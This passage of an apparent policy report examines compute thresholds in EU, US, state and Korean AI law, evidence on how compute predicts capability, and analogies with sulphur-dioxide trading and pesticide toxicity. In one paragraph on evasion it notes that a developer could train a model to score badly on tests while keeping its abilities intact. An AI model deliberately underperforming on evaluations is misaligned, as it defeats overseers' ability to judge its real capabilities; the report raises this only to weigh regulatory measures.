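The Act sets no number for when a model becomes general-purpose, but its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. In the guidelines, the European Commission turned this description into a test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but prefers it for now because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

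To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with around a billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, fell below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²². Another with only 600 million parameters exceeded it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

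The test gives only a first indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech would pass both parts, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP would count as general-purpose if it could handle a wide range of tasks.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

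The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same new data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission. In 2025, the Commission thought few modifications would reach this level.

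### Which operations count

For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples on both sides:

| Providers count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly adjusts the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
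| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Research runs that only teach the staff better methods |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers |

Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The larger model may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but none of that counts toward the smaller model's total.

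A provider can calculate the total from the model's design, with the formula given earlier, or from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

One of the Commission's eight models, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and half of that in practice, the sum is

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

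All operations count equally, however many digits the chip keeps for each number. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

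The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can now demand information, test models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

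The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked companies that the Commission has not named about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The duty to publish a summary applies to all general-purpose models, so those requests do not depend on the 10²⁵ threshold.

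### Whether the EU has moved the line

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, which requires no new legislation, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission can also add capability tests.

In July 2025, the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update to the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's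 priorities for the year in February 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. The compliance company Holistic AI has checked Article 51 against the EU's consolidated text, and its page *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* describes the article as unchanged since adoption, so the threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP.

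### The American executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Biological models take far less compute to train than large chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed models that might help someone design a pathogen.

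Owners had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. All these levels were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace them. The reporting duties ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Two other federal rules attached heavier consequences to training compute. Since January 2025, the Treasury has prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data is mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury if the system was trained with more than 10²³ operations. The Commerce Department also issued a rule that month requiring a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce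 it. Both rules restricted dealings with other countries but did not limit the size of the models American developers could train.

### California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill prohibited releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It also required yearly outside audits from 2026.

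Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill was under-inclusive because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public a false sense of security, he argued, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill was over-inclusive because it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether people used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

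Both objections also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later and which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The two bills differ in the duties they impose. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. Heim and Koessler's advice to pair a crude proxy with light duties would favour SB 53, whether or not Newsom reasoned that way.

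### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and divides developers into two tiers. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and other later training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

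Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model and, by default, send the state a summary every three months of the risks of using its models internally.

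A start-up that trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $50 million a year would have only the first set of duties. A company with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have neither set, although that is nine times the EU threshold.

Only California's legislature can change the law's definitions, including the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department must look for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues compared possible measures by similar criteria. The legislature also acknowledged in the law's text that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further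 legislation.

New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). In 2026, the legislature replaced the spending tests for developers with California's revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law now defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold alone (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies that only use or host other developers' models are exempt.

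The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit of large frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this as the first such requirement in any of the three states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence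 Safety Measures Act*, the audits start on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer. The auditor must assess whether the company substantially complies with the law, and the company must publish a summary of the findings. Members of Congress have released a discussion draft that would bring similar audits into federal law, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The thresholds side by side

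South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, also has a compute threshold, set by government decree at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of systems above it must identify and reduce risks and monitor for safety incidents. The table lists the Korean threshold with the European and American ones.

| Rule | Quantity and level | Function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Training compute above 10²³ FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Indicates who owes documentation and copyright duties | In use |
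| EU, systemic risk | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Triggers notification, testing and risk reduction, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In force |
| EU, modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Indicates when the modifier becomes a provider | In use |
| EU, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Supports designation of a model | In force |
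| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequence data | Triggered reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Triggered reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Treasury investment rule | 10²³ operations; 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for biological sequence data | Notification at the lowest level; prohibition of certain investments in China at the higher two | In effect since January 2025 |
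| US export rule for model parameters | 10²⁶ operations | Required an export licence | Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Would have triggered safety duties and audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Triggers publication and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
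| New York RAISE Act | Same two levels | Triggers publication and incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two levels | Triggers publication, incident reports and audits | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Triggers risk management | In force since January 2026 |

None of these rules limits how much compute a developer can use to train a model. In nearly all of them, crossing the threshold triggers other requirements, and the exceptions restrict investment or exports. Governments can stop a company from offering a model in some cases, as the Commission can by ordering a withdrawal, but only because of the model's risks or the provider's failure to comply.

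### How many models are above the lines

Any count of models above the thresholds is an estimate, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Researchers estimate it from the hardware, training time or the model's performance. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP. The number has risen since then, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months.

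Far fewer models have passed the American threshold of 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, written after Illinois passed its law in 2026, reports only a handful but cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. The European presumption is meant to identify models that match the most advanced, yet it already covers dozens. The state laws cover a few models from even fewer companies.

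## The case for using training compute

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable quantity for finding the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They reasoned that more compute tends to lower a model's loss, that lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and that greater capability can bring greater risk. They also cited practical advantages, including that developers can measure compute cheaply and early.

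Researchers now have enough test scores to estimate how well training compute predicts capability. The step from capability to risk is the weakest in the argument and is still mostly inference.

### From compute to loss

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cite a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

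loss = F + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and F is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become. Researchers estimate the other four numbers, all positive, from the results of many training runs. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only on less text. One split between model size and text gives the lowest loss. If developers use that split, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above F by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.15, chosen here for illustration, ten times the compute cuts that part by about 29%, and a hundred times cuts it by half. Thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP therefore differ proportionally less in expected loss than in compute.

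Many developers deliberately use a smaller model and more training text than would make the best use of their compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. An extreme case is the model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, that the European Commission found to be just above its 10²³ threshold. Legal thresholds count raw operations, so they overstate what such a model gained from its training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) corrects for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss.

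Scaling laws also vary between fields. Heim and Koessler doubted whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools, for which there is less evidence of scaling laws and data quality matters much more. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

A formula fitted to past training runs also doesn't guarantee the results of future ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim et al., 2024), a legal analysis, cites estimates that developers will have used all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Text generated by other models may postpone the shortage.

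### From loss to capability

A lower loss means better predictions of the next token, but regulators care about whether a model can complete a task. As a model steadily improves at single steps, the share of tasks it completes stays low at first and then rises steeply. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any one goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task 3% of the time. The completion rate rises to 11% at 80% per step, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%.

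Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-step task. This explanation matters little to a regulator if the harm is also all or nothing. Compute is a better guide to whether a capability will improve than to when it will become useful.

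### How closely compute tracks test scores

Mertens and colleagues collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute from its parameters and tokens and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing would earn zero, then regressed them on compute, release period and developer.

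Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. The three factors together explain 53%, which leaves 47% to differences between individual models. The 32% is a Shapley share, which Mertens and colleagues calculated by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging the increase in R-squared from compute. An ordinary R-squared of 0.32 corresponds to a correlation of 0.57, though the comparison is rough because a Shapley share is not a squared correlation. Among ten major developers, compute's share is 45%, which converts roughly to a correlation of 0.67. The invented chain at the start of this report, with a correlation of 0.8 at each link, implied a correlation of 0.64 between compute and capability, which falls between these two values.

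The regression also shows how much a model gains from ten times the compute, if developer and release period stay the same:

| Models | Number | Adjusted score after ten times the compute, starting from 50% | Variation that the three factors leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 69% | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 71% | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 75% | 32% |
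| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 61% | 39% |

The gain is much smaller among the larger models, which are the ones thresholds are meant to sort. Measurement error may explain part of the difference, because random errors in measured compute make a fitted line flatter than the true one. Several large developers do not publish their compute figures, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for 16 models. Their main findings held when they left those models out.

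The spread around the average is wide. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to perform equally well. Two models from one developer, trained with the same compute in the same period, could therefore score 65% and 35%. An efficient model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10²⁶, a wider gap than the one between the European and American thresholds. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186. Since the laws concern particular abilities, such as finding software flaws, the wider spread may be more relevant.

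The sample probably makes compute look somewhat worse than it is. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard full of fine-tuned variants, and 770 of them derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues counted each variant's training data as that of its base model, so variants of the same base are assigned the same compute even when their scores differ.

Compute seems to matter more for the best models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B. The best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took about 5,000 times as much compute, according to an outside estimate. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These percentages come from applying the regression to two models, so they do not show how well the leading models can be ranked by compute. They also depend on the average gain from compute across all 809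 models. With the smaller gain found among large models, compute would account for roughly 70% of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, instead of all of it.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reports a result that looks stronger but is weak evidence about compute. It predicts a single ability score for each model from its pre-training compute, then uses that score to predict which questions the model will answer correctly. For models and questions the method had not seen, the result was 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This figure measures how well the predictions separate the questions a given model gets right from those it gets wrong, which depends mostly on knowing which questions are hard.

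### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler have no comparable data on harm, so they reason that a better model is useful to more criminals and attracts more honest users. With more users, a biased answer, for instance, reaches more people. Both effects are plausible, but price and marketing also affect how many people use a model, and a high score on a general test does not show that a model can help with a cyberattack.

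A threshold could still rest on the more modest claim that dangerous abilities no model has yet shown will probably appear first in models trained with record amounts of compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written soon after the veto of SB 1047, calls these "anticipated" risks and points out that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Under this claim, compute only has to identify the few models most likely to do something new, and the evidence from models trained with the most compute supports that use better than it supports ranking every model. The claim covers only the first appearance of an ability, because more efficient methods later bring it to models trained with less compute.

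### Counting, checking and evading

Heim and Koessler rated eleven quantities that a law might use. They rated training compute "medium" for its correlation with risk, but "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion, outside verification and correlation with cost. They chose it because it does well enough on every criterion, although they thought other quantities, such as test results, correlated more closely with risk.

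A developer that keeps good records can easily measure its training compute. But Pistillo and colleagues note that the industry has no standard method for doing so, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies may not track exactly how much compute they used. It also suggests that they could dispute a total by claiming that they spread the compute across several models or that much of it contributed nothing to the final one.

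A cloud company can confirm how much compute a developer used in training only if the developer rents its chips, and some of the largest developers own their data centres. Transformer argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of getting caught.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that a company notify the regulator when it commits resources to pre-training. They add that the law needs to be clearer about how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold.

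Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer can train a model to score badly on a test while leaving its abilities intact, but it cannot cut training compute without weakening the model unless it improves its method. Heim and Koessler regarded such improvements as ordinary progress, not evasion. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) have since qualified this argument in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which describes techniques that raise a model's capabilities while saving training compute.

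### A first filter

Heim and Koessler's main qualification is that regulators should use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, then base the required safeguards on tests and a risk assessment of each model. They want the threshold to give regulators information about the riskiest models and to make companies put enough resources into understanding them. In the meantime, a threshold can justify a few precautions, provided the company may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler would accept stricter duties if the threshold were so high that it affected only a handful of rich companies.

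By this standard, the EU's AI Act is close to the limit. It requires every provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to reduce risks and secure the model, so compute alone could determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler argued that the Act's codes of practice could vary those safeguards with the test results, and they approved of the provider's right to contest the presumption. They also thought most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination by hiring software depends on how employers use it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

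When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom said the debate was about whether to regulate by cost and computation or to evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer objects that someone still has to choose which systems to evaluate. Testing every new model would catch some that a compute threshold misses, but would require thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no serious danger.

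### Sparing small developers

Start-ups and universities would find those evaluations hardest to afford. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train in 2017, but more than 200 had by 2024. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would burden many developers and leave regulators with more reports than they could read. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered no known model when they wrote.

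A high threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a single run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a chip rental price they called optimistic. On these figures, the American threshold seems to protect small developers much better than the European one, which a well-funded start-up could already reach in 2024.

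The protection also weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the compute a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run that costs $70 million would cost $7 million seven years later. Raising the threshold would keep small developers exempt, but it would also exempt models with capabilities no less dangerous than before. A law can avoid this choice by adding a separate test of the developer's means, as California did with revenue.

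### Compute as evidence in court

Pistillo and colleagues also consider how courts might use training compute where no statute sets a threshold. A negligence case may depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. A court might treat a very large amount of training compute as one reason to expect a model to have dangerous abilities, or to expect skilled thieves to try to steal it. If a company has publicly promised to test and secure its models, that promise might create a duty of care, and compute could help determine how much security the duty requires. Compute might also be evidence in a false-advertising case against a company that claims to follow a safety policy but doesn't.

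Agencies could use training compute in a similar way. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, might treat a large change in training compute as a sign that the software in a medical device needs a new review. These are all suggestions about how existing law could develop. A judge or official would weigh compute along with other evidence, so a weak correlation with risk would do less harm than it does in a fixed threshold. The drawback, which Kaplow identified in standards generally, is that developers would not know in advance how much compute was too much.

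When a law does set a number, Pistillo and colleagues recommend planning from the start to revise it. Congress could allow an agency to issue a new threshold immediately and take public comments afterwards. It could also set a fixed interval for reviews, since a study found that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had one.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, about a month after Heim and Koessler revised their paper. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

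Of Heim and Koessler's recommendations, counting only pre-training compute has held up least well. They gave three reasons for it: later training used little compute, the known scaling laws described pre-training, and recounting for every fine-tuned version would be impractical. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. He puts the later training at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If a model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each phase, Heim and Koessler's method would give a total of 6 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold, while California's, which includes later training, would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, above it.

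Heim has since co-written the study by Erben and colleagues, which examines cumulative compute, including later training, as a proxy for capability. The AI Act prescribes that measure, so the study does not show that Heim changed his mind. The European Commission (2025) says the study is one of six that informed its guidelines.

Heim and Koessler also expected that enhancements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that the link between compute and risk would weaken only gradually, if at all. Grok 4 was reportedly trained within a year of their revision. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that training compute is a reasonable guide for standard language models but a poorer one for agents that reason and plan, because their performance depends heavily on inference compute, the operations used to run a trained model. Pistillo and colleagues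 had already recognized that developers could improve a model by using more inference compute, but thought it might be impractical to count because developers rarely publish the figures. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference compute.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that the growth of inference compute "threatens to break this entire approach". But by October 2025 he said only that it complicates the use of thresholds, and that regulators need not abandon them. He reasoned that heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference compute, so the most capable ones will probably still use a great deal of both. Transformer had suggested that lawmakers could also count reinforcement learning or inference compute, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

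There is not yet enough data to settle how much the correlation has weakened. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis because they could not measure the compute those models use while answering. When they added these models, compute still explained 32% of the variation in scores. Training compute explained less of the progress among the best models than before, but it remained the largest factor. Ten models released by March 2025 are too few to show whether this still holds.

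## Equal quantities that carry unequal harm

A limit on tons or kilograms counts every unit the same, however much damage it does. Economists have worked out how much the damage per unit varies for sulphur dioxide, and ecologists have done the same for pesticides. Both groups have proposed counting the more harmful units more heavily. For AI, there are good figures on how much two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability, but hardly any on how much they differ in harm.

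### A ton in Oregon and a ton in New Jersey

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, aimed to halve power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions from their 1980 level. The government gave each generating unit yearly allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, based on how much fuel the unit had burned in the mid-1980s. Owners could save allowances for later years or sell them to a plant anywhere in the country. From 2000 the programme covered every unit above 25 megawatts.

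A plant just upwind of New York could therefore buy an allowance from a plant in rural Oregon and emit one more ton while the Oregon plant emitted one less. The national total would stay the same, but many more people would breathe the gas.

In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) estimated the damage from one extra ton of emissions at each source of air pollution in the continental United States. They used a computer model that follows emissions through the air to the people who breathe them, then to illness and early death, and puts a dollar value on the harm. They ran the model with actual 2002 emissions, then again with one more ton of one pollutant at one source. The difference in national damage is the harm done by that ton. Repeating this for six pollutants and about 10,000 sources took 60,000 runs.

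According to a summary written for the Cato Institute, the median source of sulphur dioxide did $970 of damage per ton. At the extremes, cutting 50 tons in Klamath County, Oregon, did as much good as cutting one ton in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City. For fine particles, the largest such ratio was about 170 to 1.

Counting tons also misses differences in harm between sources close to each other and between chimneys of different heights. An earlier draft, Muller and Mendelsohn's *Efficient Pollution Regulations* (2007), put the damage from a ton of fine particles at $23,000 in Chicago and $5,200 in Kankakee County, 35 miles away. Eight tons of sulphur dioxide from a Manhattan power station with a 495-foot stack did as much damage as one ton released at street level in the same city, because the tall stack spreads the gas over a wider area with fewer people in it.

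### Trading harm instead of tons

Muller and Mendelsohn proposed to keep the market but change the exchange rate between plants:

tons that the seller must cut for each extra ton the buyer emits = harm per ton at the buyer's plant / harm per ton at the seller's plant

Suppose a ton of emissions does $5,000 of harm at the buyer's plant and $100 at the seller's. Trading one for one adds $4,900 of harm. At an exchange rate of 50 to 1, the buyer's extra ton adds $5,000 of harm and the seller's 50-ton cut removes $5,000, so the total doesn't change. The buyer also has to pay for 50 allowances instead of one, and may find a scrubber cheaper.

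A fixed exchange rate works only if the harm per ton stays about the same as plants' emissions rise or fall. The 2007 draft tested this at four sources by raising emissions from one ton to 10,000, and found that the harm from each additional ton hardly changed. The exchange rates also barely changed when Muller and Mendelsohn valued deaths in three different ways, because the rates depend mostly on where the wind carries the pollution and how many people live there. Officials who disagree about the value of a life could therefore agree on the exchange rates, though they would still disagree about how many total tons to allow.

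Other designs have worse practical problems. The government could divide the country into zones and allow trading only within each, but some zones would have so few traders that one might manipulate the price. It could also issue separate permits for every place where pollution lands, but each plant would then have to trade in dozens of markets.

Muller and Mendelsohn estimated in 2009 that exchange rates based on harm would save between $310 million and $940 million a year. The later paper *Optimal Trading Ratios for Pollution Permit Markets* cites a 2012 correction to the mortality rates they used, so this range is best read as an early estimate.

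Congress could not have written such exchange rates into the law in 1990. Regulators had no figures for the harm from each plant, and the programme was originally meant to protect soil, forests and fresh water from acid. Researchers established only later that most of the benefit came from people living longer. Rates chosen in 1990 would probably have given priority to plants upwind of vulnerable lakes, and some would not have matched the harm to health.

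### What trading did to people's health

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, compared the programme's results in 2002 with two alternatives, giving all amounts in 1995 dollars. The first was a single maximum emission rate for 761 older coal-fired units, set to keep their total emissions at the actual level. Compared with this rule, trading saved the owners about $200 million, or a fifth of their compliance costs. It also did $170 million less damage to health and caused 25 fewer deaths.

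That comparison leaves out an important effect of trading. The 761 units emitted about 7 million tons in 2002, although their allowances for the year covered only 5 million. Allowances bought from other units covered about two thirds of the difference, and the hypothetical emission rate used in the comparison still allowed those tons.

For the second alternative, Chan and colleagues supposed that no unit in the programme had traded. Each unit would have emitted what its own allowances permitted, including any saved allowances it used that year. Compared with this alternative, trading increased the damage to health by $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, and caused 386 more deaths. The increase in damage was $750 million with a lower value for each life, and $3.4 billion with a stronger assumed link between fine particles and death.

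The harm rose because the sellers tended to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, and the buyers in the Midwest and East. Low-sulphur coal comes mostly from western mines and is expensive to haul across the country, so eastern plants faced higher costs to cut emissions and bought allowances instead. Trading therefore moved emissions to places where each ton did more harm, because those were also the places where cutting emissions cost the most, which is the kind of correlation Stavins warned about.

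Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion of harm from the $200 million of savings and concluding that trading was a mistake, because the savings are for 761 units and the harm is for all units. They also regard $200 million as a lower bound. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, were more critical, and said it wasn't clear that one-for-one trading was more efficient than comparable regulation without trading. They too wanted to weight each ton by the damage it does.

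Although damage per ton differed by a factor of 50 between the extremes, total damage rose by only 1.8%, because most emissions stayed where they were. The older coal units bought allowances for roughly 1.3 million tons, while the whole programme emitted 10.2 million, and few of those trades can have been between places as different as Klamath and Hudson. When a regulated quantity doesn't track harm, the added damage depends on how much activity shifts toward the more harmful units and on how much more harmful they are.

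### Lighter insecticides that are worse for bees

The harm done by a given weight of pesticide varies far more than the harm done by a ton of sulphur dioxide. Before a pesticide goes on sale, regulators use laboratory tests to set the concentration above which its effect on a group of species becomes unacceptable. *A systemic large-scale assessment of risks from pesticide use* (Bub, 2023) gives this threshold for fish as 3 nanograms per litre of water for the insecticide deltamethrin and 110 milligrams per litre for imidacloprid, so by this measure a gram of deltamethrin is as toxic to fish as 37 tonnes of imidacloprid. But imidacloprid is among the most toxic insecticides in use for bees and other pollinators, so no single weighting for toxicity per kilogram can be right for both fish and bees.

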